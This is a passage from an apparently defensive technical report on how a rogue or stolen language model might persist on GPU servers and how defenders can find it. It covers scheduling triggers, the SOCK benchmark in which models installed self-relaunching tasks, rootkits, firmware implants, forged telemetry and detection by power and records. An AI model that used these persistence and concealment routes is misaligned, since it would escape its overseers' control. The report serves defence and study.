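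GPU memory is the most serious problem. Split across two 80-gigabyte cards, the 8-bit weights take up about 60 gigabytes on each. If a legitimate job is using 30 gigabytes of either card, only 50 are left there and the model can't load. vLLM recommends four H100s for the 8-bit version, so two are a tight fit even when empty. According to vLLM, a 4-bit version can run on a single 80-gigabyte card, but the owner would still have to leave that card almost unused.

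The owner's own programs also start automatically after a reboot. If they take the GPU memory first, the model fails to load. If the model loads first, the owner's programs fail for lack of memory, and whoever investigates will see which process is using it. A service that keeps retrying, as MoonWind's did, could restart the model once the GPUs are free, though each failed attempt may leave errors in the logs. The malware could therefore survive for months on a busy server while the model ran only between the owner's jobs, but the model could come back after every reboot if the server's GPUs were idle.

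### Servers that last and machines that get rebuilt

The example also assumes that the server keeps the contents of its disk. That is realistic for a workstation in a university laboratory, which may run for years without anyone reinstalling the operating system. Tasks, services, startup entries, accounts, keys and the model's weights all survive an ordinary reboot there.

In many cloud systems, administrators create worker machines as needed from an image, a saved copy of a disk with the operating system and software already installed. They delete a worker when it develops a fault or the workload falls, and any replacement starts from the clean image. Any restart entry that an intruder made on the old worker disappears with its disk, along with any added accounts, keys and weights stored there. Some long-lived systems behave similarly. MITRE notes that ESXi, a widely used hypervisor, keeps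 changes to most of its files in working memory and loses them at a reboot, although intruders can get around this by misusing its software packages.

To survive a rebuild, an intruder has to change something outside the worker, such as the image it is built from or the software that assigns work to the machines. MITRE says that a malicious image can provide persistent access if the system always builds from the latest version. Kubernetes, a common example of software that assigns work, runs programs in containers, which package a program with the other software it needs. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2021) explains that such a system can maintain a set number of containers over time. If one worker disappears, the system starts the container on another, so the intruder's program no longer depends on any particular disk.

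Scheduling a job through the cluster is a more durable trigger than a local service, but it exposes the intruder to whoever manages the cluster. Defenders can review new jobs and containers centrally instead of searching each worker, and MITRE recommends comparing them with what the cluster normally runs. The scheduling software normally finds a worker with free GPUs by counting the cards that each job requests, so an unauthorised job shows up in the cluster's record of who is using its GPUs.

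The weights must also be stored outside the worker. Adding 119 gigabytes to an image would make it many times larger than usual and slow the creation of every new machine. Shared storage is a more natural place, since AI companies already keep models there and workers can load them without downloading them again from the internet. If defenders rebuild every worker but don't check the shared storage, the weights may still be available when the next worker starts.

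### What SOCK tested

AI agents can already set up some of the simpler triggers by themselves. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models five command-line tasks in a set of containers. They rated persistence on a scale from 0 to 5, but their tasks covered only the bottom half.

| Level | Form of persistence | Task in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None beyond the life of the program that started it | Copy the agent's program; start a new process; copy the program to a neighbouring container |
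| 1 | Hidden background process or service | Leave a process running after the original action ends |
| 2 | Scheduled relaunch | Install a scheduled task that restarts the agent or a harmless script |
| 3 | Deep system integration with automatic restart | None |
| 4 | Rootkits and changes to the core of the operating system | None |
| 5 | Hypervisor or hardware | None |

The models completed 26 of the 40 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, so each must have installed a working scheduled task. Grok 4 passed three, and GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed two each. The highest persistence level any model reached was 2, which was also the highest the tasks allowed.

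These counts are a poor guide to what the models could do. Each model seems to have had only one attempt at each task. Scheduling a script is routine work for an administrator, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were among the strongest programming models of their time, so refusals or problems with the test software may explain some of their failures. The benchmark's overall score is harder to interpret because it combines success with speed, use of resources and the number of detectable events the model caused. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both passed all five tasks, but Flash tied for first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed only two, and Pro came last.

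SOCK also did not test whether a language model could keep itself running. By default, Raizada and colleagues gave each container about 2 gigabytes of memory and 1 gigabyte of disk space. The one-GPU model's weights would need 27 times that much disk. The agents copied and restarted a small program, while the model directing it ran elsewhere. In this report's terms, they installed a trigger for a loader. They did not have to find a free GPU, load any weights, survive a clean-up or compete with an owner's jobs.

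Raizada and colleagues describe the ability to obtain and pay for computing power as central to persistence beyond level 2 or 3, but they left it out because it was too complex to simulate. Their scale ranks methods by how deeply a program embeds itself in a machine, which makes sense for small malware. A language model at level 5 would be much harder to remove than one at level 2, but it would need just as much free GPU memory.

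## Rootkits, and who can still see a heavy GPU workload

An administrator who suspects that something is using a server's GPUs normally starts by checking the operating system's list of running programs and how much memory each one uses. A rootkit is software that alters what the operating system reports, so that files, processes or connections do not appear. It could leave a language model off the list, but the model would still fill the GPU's memory and draw electricity.

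### How a rootkit changes the answer

A program that lists processes calls a function in a shared library, which passes the request to the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls memory, processes and devices). The kernel then returns a list. File browsers, network monitors and many security scanners get their information the same way. A rootkit intercepts this exchange and removes certain entries before the list reaches the program. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1014 Rootkit Mappings* defines rootkits by this interception and notes that it can happen at the level of ordinary programs, the kernel, the hypervisor or the firmware.

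User-level rootkits change the libraries that ordinary programs use. They affect only programs that load the altered library, so a tool that queries the kernel directly may still get accurate information. Winnti for Linux, an espionage tool, hid its activity with a modified copy of an open-source rootkit called Azazel, according to MITRE. Researchers at the security company Chronicle found the tool in 2019.

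Kernel-level rootkits are more powerful because every program on the machine relies on the kernel for information about the system. Uroburos, which the US government attributes to Russia's security service, used a kernel module to hide its components from the operating system's lists. The German security firm G Data described it in 2014, and one component dated from 2011, so the tool had probably gone unnoticed for about three years. The FBI later learned to decode the traffic between infected computers and used this to disable the network in 2023.

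A hypervisor-level rootkit sits underneath the operating system, which then runs as a virtual machine and cannot reliably detect what is below it. Researchers demonstrated the idea in 2006 with the prototypes SubVirt and Blue Pill. In the best-known real case, described by Mandiant in 2022, intruders installed backdoors in ESXi hypervisors that let them run commands inside the virtual machines without logging in. Investigators had noticed commands on a Windows virtual machine that came from a legitimate VMware program, and they traced these back to the hypervisor. The backdoors were mainly a means of control, so "rootkit" fits them only loosely.

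MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Kernel/User-Level Rootkit Behavior Across Platforms* (2025) recommends looking for rootkits by watching for unexpected drivers, hidden services and changes to the components that start the machine. Many organisations accept only drivers with a valid digital signature, which makes a kernel-level rootkit harder to install, but some older systems still allow unsigned drivers.

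Another approach is to get the same information in two ways and compare the results. In 2005 the programmer Mark Russinovich ran a tool that compared the operating system's list of files with what the tool read directly from the disk. The two lists differed on his own computer, because copy-protection software from a Sony BMG music CD had installed a kernel-level rootkit.

That comparison is easier to make for a language model than for a small spying tool. Suppose a rootkit hides the two-GPU model and makes the monitoring tool show two empty 80-gigabyte cards. If a colleague then starts a job that needs 40 gigabytes on each card, it fails because the hidden model is still using the memory and only about 20 gigabytes per card are free.

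### Small code in GPU memory

Some early experiments hid malware on the GPU. In 2013, researchers at Columbia University and the Greek research institute FORTH built a keylogger that ran on the GPU and used almost none of its capacity. In 2015, anonymous developers released Jellyfish, a proof-of-concept Linux rootkit that ran partly on the GPU.

These projects were meant to hide very small programs from antivirus software. Security products scanned ordinary memory and mostly ignored the GPU's, so a little code there could go unnoticed among gigabytes of images and other data. A language model needs most of the card's memory, so its memory use would be conspicuous even if no scanner could read the contents.

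GPU memory also loses its contents when the power goes off, so any such program would still need something on disk to reload it after a restart.

### Observation points and who controls them

The table divides the observation points from the introduction into ten. The last column concerns an intruder who fully controls the machine's operating system but nothing else.

| Observation point | What it measures | Who normally reads it | Can software on the machine falsify it? |
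|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's own tools | Processes, files, memory and connections | Administrators, security software | Yes |
| GPU telemetry | Memory in use, activity, power, temperature and clock speeds | Administrators, monitoring systems | Yes, by altering the readings before they leave the machine |
| Other users' jobs | Whether memory is really available | Anyone who shares the machine | No |
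| Job scheduler | Submitted jobs and the GPUs assigned to them | Cluster administrators | Not the central record, but the machine can misreport its own state |
| Hypervisor | Each virtual machine's use of processors, memory, disk and network | Virtualisation staff, cloud providers | Not from inside a virtual machine |
| Management controller | Power, temperature and fan speeds of the whole server | Hardware staff | Not normally, because it is a separate small computer |
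| Network flow records | Which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much | Network and security staff | No, if a router or switch makes the record |
| Rack power meter | Electricity used by a group of servers | Data-centre staff | No |
| Cooling system | Heat removed, and air or coolant temperatures | Data-centre staff | No |
| Cloud bill | Machines and services charged to an account | Finance staff, the account's owner | No, because the provider keeps it |

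Only the first two depend entirely on software that this intruder could alter. GPU telemetry means the card's automatic readings. They come from sensors in the hardware but pass through a driver and other software on the same machine, so they are less independent than they may seem. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that an adversary with enough control over that software can return forged values. Their method therefore needs hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

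The scheduler's record lists the jobs that people submitted, so a model that an intruder started directly on the machine has no entry. The record is therefore most useful when compared with another, such as the management controller's power readings. If the scheduler lists no job on a server but the controller reports hundreds of watts more than usual, that discrepancy alone gives a defender good reason to investigate.

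Hypervisors often give a virtual machine direct control of a GPU. An administrator can then see from the hypervisor which virtual machine has the card, but little about what the card is doing. The hypervisor itself can also go unmonitored. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), many hypervisors run proprietary operating systems that standard security tools do not support, and intruders can create unmanaged virtual machines on them without triggering an alert.

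Rack meter readings are hard to falsify, but they are coarse. In a rack that normally draws 40 kilowatts, two H100s at full power add 3.5%, which is easy to miss if the other servers' loads vary. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the same load shows up in the cooling system a little later. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports that a single NVIDIA L40S took about two minutes to settle at 66°C after a heavy job began.

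Cloud providers usually charge for as long as a rented machine exists, whether or not it does any work. If an intruder starts a new GPU machine on a stolen account, the charge shows up on the victim's bill, but running a model on a GPU the victim already rents may add nothing to it.

These differences support most of the claim that a rootkit cannot change physical consumption or records kept elsewhere. The part about records holds only if the intruder does not control the accounts that manage them. Someone who has stolen a network administrator's password may be able to delete flow records without touching the router's hardware. Mandiant reports that skilled intruders clear logs to obstruct investigators, and advises organisations to send logs to central storage immediately and set an alert for any machine that unexpectedly stops sending them.

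### Recognising a workload from GPU counters

A meter may show that a machine is busy without showing what it is doing. Most recent research on identifying a machine's workload comes from AI governance, where an inspector might want to check that a company is not secretly training a large model. In these studies, the machine's owner is the adversary. An owner whose machine has been compromised is in a better position than the inspector, because they know which jobs are legitimate and can attach any meter. But few owners watch their machines as closely as the inspector in these studies does.

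Rahman and Tajdari collected nine standard readings once a second from nine models of NVIDIA GPU, ranging from a laptop card to the data-centre B200. They recorded about 1,400 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many simple decision rules, to classify each 30-second stretch as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else.

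The method also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy was at least 99.4% on undisguised workloads. Disguises the classifier was not trained on could reduce detection, to 43% in the hardest case.

The classifier's main limitation for finding an unauthorised language model is that it groups inference, which an intruder's model would be doing, with video editing and an idle card. The study shows that ordinary counters contain enough information to tell kinds of work apart, but it doesn't measure how well they would detect inference on a machine where nobody should be running any.

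The study of the L40S also shows why defenders should compare several readings. It sampled the card ten times a second under different loads, including a stand-in for a cryptocurrency miner. The utilisation reported for the miner did not match the card's clock state, so an administrator who looked only at utilisation could have misjudged how hard the card was working. Another test, copying data out of GPU memory, left power and temperature unusually low, so an administrator who checked only those two readings could have missed the copying.

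### Reading the power supply from outside

A probe on the power cable avoids the problem of forged readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on language models it had not seen before. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 55%.

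This is closer to what a defender needs because it treats inference as a separate category. But the inference traces covered only the stage in which a model reads a prompt, not the word-by-word generation that takes up most of an agent's working time. Generation loads the GPU differently, so the 97% figure may not apply to it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did include text generation. He gave the software recordings of permitted work only (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle), and it flagged anything that did not resemble them. This suits an owner better than teaching a classifier to recognize forbidden work, because an owner usually knows what a server is supposed to do but can't know in advance what an intruder will run.

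The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the text-generation windows and 0.1% of the idle ones. To reduce false alarms, Kimpson required at least three of five consecutive windows to be flagged. With this rule, the software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

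Another of Kimpson's tests is more relevant to an intruder's model than the main result. When he left out prompt reading, an ordinary part of inference, from the recordings of permitted work, the monitor flagged every window of prompt reading. An unfamiliar language model would probably stand out in the same way on a server that normally runs weather simulations. If the server's permitted work is already inference, a second model could look much like the first, but the experiment did not test that. The language model in these recordings also had only 168 million parameters, and all the measurements came from a single card.

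### What a power meter cannot tell

Measuring how much hidden work took place is harder than noticing that something unusual is happening. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple account of where a machine's energy goes:

total energy = declared work × its energy per operation + hidden work × its energy per operation + overhead

The meter gives only the total. The energy per operation depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format and the chip's voltage, none of which a meter outside the machine can measure. Overhead, such as fans and idle circuits, varies too. If an honest job might use anything from 8 to 10 kilowatt-hours, a reading of 10 could come from the honest job alone, or from a cheap version of it next to 2 kilowatt-hours of something else. The hidden work that energy readings cannot rule out is therefore at most:

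(declared work × range of its energy per operation + range of overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On NVIDIA A100 cards, the researchers found that in the worst case a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed one because capacity is measured in the number format of the declared work, and hidden work could use a faster format. That limit assumes that every condition favours the cheater, but a schedule the researchers ran still hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. With the strictest extra conditions, including the right to repeat the declared work and measure it, the limit fell to 0.059.

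If the declared work is zero, the formula's first term disappears and only the uncertainty about overhead remains. A power meter therefore detects hidden work well on a server that should be idle, but poorly on a busy one. An intruder also has less freedom than the cheating operator in this study, who controlled how both the legitimate and the hidden work ran.

Power meters for a whole building have a different limitation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated power readings to look for the rhythm of large training runs. The GPUs in such a run compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. With at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute recordings that contained no training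 run.

Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. In the simulation, the software has to distinguish training from inference, which is treated as the innocent activity. A facility meter could work very well for an inspector looking for a secret training run but give no specific sign of an intruder's language model. The meter's total would include the model's electricity, but somebody would have to notice that the total was too high.

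### Network traffic

Network studies have mostly looked for cryptocurrency miners, which stay in regular contact with a mining pool, a service that hands out work and shares the rewards. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that works even when this traffic is encrypted. A classifier picks out suspicious connections by the timing, duration and size of their messages. The detector then contacts the server at the other end, as a miner would, and checks whether it answers like a mining pool.

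The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of its targets and most of its alerts are correct. Shi and colleagues say that contacting the server brought false positives below 5%, compared with industry averages of around 30%. They generated most of the mining traffic in their laboratory and took the ordinary traffic from a public collection recorded in 2017, so some of the accuracy may reflect differences between the networks rather than between mining and normal use.

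Much of this method would not work for a language model. Miners for a given currency use a common protocol to connect to a limited set of pools, so a defender knows what to look for and can confirm a suspicion. A model has no equivalent of a pool, so a person would have to judge what a large download or an unfamiliar destination in the flow records meant.

### Why accurate detectors can produce mostly false alarms

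Accuracy of 97% or 99% can mislead when what a detector looks for is rare. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) tested six common methods in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*. No public dataset of cloud cryptojacking existed, so they used two substitutes. One was traffic from internet-connected devices, with 104,381 normal events and 3,005 attacks in the test portion.

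Five of the six methods caught about 97% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the normal events. There were so many normal events that this produced nearly 4,000 false alerts, about 57% of all the alerts from these methods. The sixth method produced almost no false alerts but missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

The same paper gives two reasons to doubt near-perfect laboratory results. One method scored 99.996% before the researchers cleaned the data, largely because the attacks had happened in blocks of time and could be identified from their timestamps. On the second dataset, accuracy was above 99.5% when the test attacks resembled the training ones, but 77 to 80% when the test included new types.

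If one GPU in a cluster of 1,000 is doing something forbidden and a defender checks each GPU once, a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates will probably flag that GPU along with about 31 that are not. Repeated checks help, as Kimpson's rule of three windows out of five shows. But even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 2,700 a day across the cluster, and that rate is based on a single observed alarm.

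A defender with good records of GPU assignments may not need a classifier, since a full but unassigned GPU is suspicious whatever program it is running. Classification is most useful where many people run legitimate heavy jobs, but false alarms are also most common there.

### Whether anyone is looking

All of these signals are useful only if someone reads them and has the authority to act. The best recent figures on how long intruders go unnoticed are in Mandiant's 2026 report, which covers the targeted attacks it investigated during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days overall, but 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and use the access that comes with them. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days.

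These numbers come from cases serious enough for an organisation to hire investigators, so they are weak evidence about home computers or small businesses. They also don't measure how long a language model would last. The longest stays involved lightweight programs on unmonitored equipment, or people with legitimate access, and none of those intruders needed to occupy a GPU.

Victims often don't discover an intrusion themselves. In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the organisation was the first to find evidence of the intrusion, up from 43% the year before. An outside party told the victim in another 34%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%, usually to demand money. Someone who wanted to keep a language model running would have no reason to announce it. An outsider could notice if the model attacked other networks, but couldn't see the victim's power meter or GPU memory.

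Records can also expire before anyone needs them. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which Mandiant considers too short for the longest intrusions. The clearest network evidence of a model would probably be the flow record of its weights arriving. If investigators discovered the model after 393 days, that record would have been gone for about ten months. Organisations usually keep electricity and cloud bills longer for accounting, but a monthly total gives much less detail.

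A defender who monitors GPU load needs a record of normal use, and an intruder who arrived first can distort that record. Kimpson tested what happens if forbidden work is already running while the monitor records its examples of permitted work. The monitor could then miss hidden training without raising any false alarms that would reveal the fault. Similarly, a company that starts measuring its GPUs four months after an espionage group moved in could treat the intruder's load as normal. It can reduce that risk by checking the first recordings against the scheduler's list of jobs, or by recording a server just rebuilt from a clean image.

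## Firmware implants and the limits of their storage

Wiping a server's disk removes the scheduled tasks, services, rootkits and model weights on it, but not the firmware, which is the software in the chips that start and manage the machine. A firmware implant is malicious code stored in those chips. It runs before the operating system, so it can put an intruder's program back after the operating system is reinstalled.

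### From power-on to the operating system

When a computer starts, its memory is empty and it can't yet read its disk. The processor therefore begins with code from a flash chip on the motherboard, which keeps its contents without power. On nearly all current PCs and servers, this code follows a standard called UEFI. The code prepares the processor and memory, loads drivers for devices such as disks and network cards, and chooses a device to start from. It then runs a boot loader, a small program normally stored in a separate section of the disk called the EFI system partition. The boot loader starts the kernel, and the kernel starts everything else, including security software.

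An intruder can interfere with this sequence in the flash chip or on the disk. Code in the chip survives even if the owner replaces the disk. A bootkit, which alters or replaces the boot loader, runs almost as early, but wiping the whole disk removes it. Security companies sometimes call both kinds bootkits or rootkits.

Many servers can also hold an implant in their management controller, which the previous section described as a source of power readings. HP's version, iLO, has its own processor, memory, storage and network card, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. The security firm Synacktiv notes that iLO 4 also keeps its firmware on a dedicated flash chip.

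### Implants and bootkits found on real machines

The first UEFI implant that researchers found on a victim's computer imitated an anti-theft product. LoJack, which many laptop makers include in their firmware, puts a small tracking program back on the disk if a thief reinstalls Windows. *LoJax* (2018), a report by the security company ESET, describes how the espionage group Sednit (also called Fancy Bear) altered an old copy of that program to contact the group's servers. Sednit then built a firmware module that wrote the program to the Windows disk and arranged for it to run as a service. The program could download further malware, though ESET never saw it do so.

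ESET first found the altered program, then found tools with it that could read and rewrite firmware. A scan of the firmware chip later confirmed that at least one machine was infected. To remove the implant, the owner has to rewrite the chip with clean firmware or replace the motherboard.

In 2021, the Russian security company Kaspersky also used a firmware scanner to find MoonBounce on a single machine. It attributes the implant to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group, with medium to high confidence. MoonBounce altered an existing part of the motherboard firmware and ran only in memory, so the infection left no files on the disk. It tried to download another program from a server, but Kaspersky could not obtain a copy of that program. As with LoJax, removing MoonBounce means rewriting the chip. A third implant, CosmicStrand, works in a similar way. According to Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand*, the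 implant's main purpose is to download a malicious program each time the operating system starts, and its use dates back to the end of 2016.

At least one implant has targeted management controllers. In 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz discovered iLOBleed, which infected the iLO firmware in HP servers. It wiped the server's disks rather than loading a spying tool, and it could wipe them again after the owner reinstalled the operating system, according to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*. It also blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded. The false version number exposed it because it didn't match the login page, which still had the older version's design.

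An ordinary update does not remove iLOBleed, so the owner probably has to rewrite the controller's chip by a route the implant does not control, or replace the hardware. HPE, which makes the servers, fixed the underlying flaw in 2017 (HPE, 2022). But Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, found 5,126 controllers of the affected generation reachable from the internet. An implant that can fake a version number could presumably fake a power reading too, although a meter on the rack would still be accurate.

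BlackLotus, a bootkit sold on hacking forums for $5,000, occupies about 80 kilobytes on the EFI system partition, according to ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023). Each time the computer starts, BlackLotus loads a driver that protects its files and a small program that downloads whatever the operator wants to run. In late 2022, ESET noticed the downloader in reports from its customers' computers and traced it back to the bootkit. The safest way to remove BlackLotus is to reinstall Windows and delete a key that the bootkit adds to the motherboard's list of trusted keys. Someone must be at the machine to delete the key.

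A similar bootkit, BlackX, appeared in early 2026 in an espionage campaign against diplomatic agencies in Central Asia, where it mainly installed spying tools. TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop* reports that Kaspersky's researchers named the bootkit and attributed it to APT41 with medium confidence.

All of these programs except iLOBleed exist to start or fetch something else, so they are already close to the loader that a language model would need. But LoJax, MoonBounce, BlackLotus and BlackX all target Windows, while most GPU servers run Linux. Sednit's installation tool was also tailored to one firmware image. An intruder who wanted a similar implant on a GPU server would probably have to redevelop much of it for that model of server.

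### What fits in a firmware chip

Motherboard firmware chips commonly hold 16 or 32 megabytes. The table compares the larger size with BlackLotus and the three example models.

| Program | Size | Compared with a 32 MB chip |
|---|---|---|
| BlackLotus | 80 kB | One four-hundredth |
| One-GPU model, 8 bits | 27 GB | About 840 times as large |
| Two-GPU model | 119 GB | About 3,700 times as large |
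| Trillion-parameter model, 4 bits | 610 GB | About 19,000 times as large |

Some servers have larger chips, but doubling the capacity only halves these ratios. An implant can't use the whole chip either, because the computer needs its ordinary firmware to start. Sednit's tool checked whether the firmware had enough free space before adding even its small module.

Compression cannot make these models small enough to fit. Squeezing the one-GPU model into 32 megabytes would leave less than a hundredth of a bit per parameter, while the smallest published version of the trillion-parameter model still uses nearly 1.8 bits per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, an empty chip would hold 64 million parameters, about half as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write fluent sentences but could not reliably carry out tasks.

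Motherboard firmware can therefore preserve a loader, but none of the three models. A bootkit has more room, since the weights could sit elsewhere on the same disk, but wiping that disk deletes both.

### Getting the model back after a disk wipe

Suppose an administrator finds the two-GPU model on a company server, wipes the disk and reinstalls the operating system, but misses an implant in the motherboard firmware. When the server next starts, the implant writes a loader to the disk. The intruder regains access within minutes, but the loader doesn't restore the model, which was erased when the disk was wiped.

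The loader first needs a source for the weights. Open-weight models are fairly easy to get because anyone can download them from public sites. If the intruder has trained the model further, the only copies may be on the intruder's servers or on other compromised machines. Defenders who learned those addresses in the first investigation can block them or ask the hosting company to shut down the machines.

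A newly wiped server should have enough free disk space, but it may lack a GPU driver until the administrator installs one. The loader would also have to carry or download the inference software.

The server then has to download the weights again, which takes at least 16 minutes on a gigabit connection. There are few legitimate reasons for a server to download 119 gigabytes from an unfamiliar address just after a security incident, and its administrators are probably watching it more closely than before. If the company's firewall lets the server contact only approved addresses, the download may fail, leaving the intruder with access to the server and its two GPUs but no model to run on them.

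A small spying tool would face few of these obstacles, so the same implant is much better at restoring conventional malware than at restoring a language model.

### What Secure Boot checks

Secure Boot is a UEFI feature that checks a program's digital signature before running it during startup. The Hacker News' *11 Old Microsoft-Signed Linux UEFI Shims Could Let Attackers Bypass Secure Boot* (2026) describes the usual sequence on Linux. The firmware checks a small program called a shim against a Microsoft certificate stored on the motherboard. The shim then checks the main boot loader, which checks the kernel. Startup should stop if any signature is missing or invalid.

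A valid signature shows who approved a program, but the program may still contain a flaw. Secure Boot therefore also checks a revocation list of signed programs it should no longer trust. BlackLotus got past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines by using its own copies of old Microsoft programs with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in newer versions more than a year earlier but had not revoked the old ones. Revocation is slow partly because it can stop thousands of older computers, recovery disks and backups from starting.

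In 2026, BlackX exploited the same flaw that BlackLotus had, and all its victims had fully updated Windows, according to TecnoAndroid. Microsoft's update did not revoke the relevant certificate automatically, and the administrators had not enabled the revocation manually.

In July 2026, ESET (2026) reported 11 more old Microsoft-signed shims that could bypass Secure Boot. An intruder could copy one to any machine that trusted the signing certificate, whatever its operating system. The certificate expired in June, but machines generally still accept programs signed before a certificate expires, so the shims also had to go on the revocation list. Microsoft added them in its June updates. According to The Hacker News, intruders could have used the shims to install the bootkits BlackLotus, HybridPetya and Bootkitty, the last of which targets Linux.

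Secure Boot would not have stopped LoJax even without these failures, because it relies on code in the motherboard's flash chip, where LoJax was already installed. Protection against this kind of implant has to start in hardware. Intel's Boot Guard, available since 2013, checks the firmware before the processor runs it. ESET concluded that a properly configured version would have prevented the infected machine from starting. The machine with MoonBounce did not support Boot Guard.

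### Measurement and attestation

Secure Boot blocks programs that fail a check. Measured boot instead records what ran, so that someone can examine the record afterwards. Before each stage starts, the previous one computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes at all. A security chip called a TPM combines the fingerprints in a register:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next program)

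Software can add to this chain but cannot set the register to a value of its choice. If one program in the sequence differs from the approved version, every later value differs too.

In remote attestation, another computer sends the TPM a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with its register values. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old, clean response. The other computer then compares the register values with a list of expected values. A company can use this to keep an altered server out of its cluster, but it needs an accurate list and has to revise it after every legitimate firmware update.

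BlackLotus shows that measurement can be effective. BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption feature, can use the TPM to check that the startup files have not changed. BlackLotus changes those files, so the next startup would have brought up a recovery screen and alerted the owner. To avoid this, its installer first turned off BitLocker's protection, a change that defenders can look for.

Both kinds of check can fail if approved firmware has a flaw that lets an intruder take control while the firmware is running. In October 2026, news outlets reported such a flaw in EDK II, free code on which most manufacturers base their UEFI firmware. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found it in the part that starts computers over a network. An attacker could run code before Secure Boot or measured boot had checked any part of the operating system, according to 24-ore's *Defekt kritik në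 firmware-in UEFI lejon ekzekutimin e kodit*. The attack would leave the firmware on the chip unaltered, so checking its signature or fingerprint would reveal nothing wrong.

TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* warns that fixes for the flaw could take months to reach most servers, because each firmware maker has to adapt and distribute its own. According to 24-ore, computers that start only from their own disks are not affected, so the exposure is narrower than TechRadar's title suggests. Neither outlet reports any known attacks. The flaw lets an attacker's code run once and does not itself provide persistence, but a single run could be enough to install something permanent, as Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026) explains.

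These checks normally cover the software that starts the machine, not every program that runs later, so passing all of them is little evidence that a server isn't running an unauthorised language model. If an intruder with a stolen password starts a model as an ordinary service, the firmware, boot loader and kernel are all genuine and the server passes attestation. The checks are useful against hidden loaders, but defenders still have to look at GPU memory and job records to find the model itself.

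### What a firmware implant would still be worth

For a language model, keeping access to the hardware may matter more than keeping a particular copy of the weights. The two-GPU model is free to download, but renting the two H100s it runs on would cost $44,000 to $70,000 a year at the rates Air and colleagues estimate. An intruder who still has the server can replace lost weights in an afternoon, but losing the server means finding another machine with enough free GPU memory, even if the intruder has kept a copy of the weights.

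ESET inferred a similar purpose for LoJax. It was the only Sednit tool on some computers, presumably so that the group could get back into the network if it lost its other access. An implant on a GPU server could likewise preserve access without a model running. It would use almost no electricity or GPU memory while dormant, so it would not produce the signs that expose a running model.

However, access is useful only if the GPUs are free. An owner who reinstalls a server usually wants to use it again, and the implant can't make room on the GPUs for a model.

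Developing a firmware implant also costs more than the alternatives. ESET found that Sednit rarely used LoJax, and Kaspersky found MoonBounce on only one machine, although these small numbers may partly reflect how few computers anyone scans for firmware implants. A stolen administrator password can also survive a disk wipe if the owner doesn't change it, and it can give access to more than one server. A firmware implant makes most sense for an intruder who wants a particular GPU server enough to develop code for its firmware and expects the owner to clean the disk but keep the machine.

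## Living off the land, and using a model that someone else is already running

An intruder with a stolen administrator password may not need to install anything. They can log in like a member of staff and use the legitimate software already on the computer instead of malware. Security specialists call this living off the land.

Every operating system includes programs for listing users, copying files, changing settings and controlling other computers remotely. Administrators use them routinely, and antivirus software allows them because they are genuine. An intruder who uses these programs leaves few unfamiliar files to find, so defenders have to look for unusual behaviour, such as a network administration tool running on an accountant's laptop.

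### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a group sponsored by the Chinese state, has used this approach against American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In February 2024, US agencies and their partners in four other countries reported in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The US agencies believe the group was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis or war.

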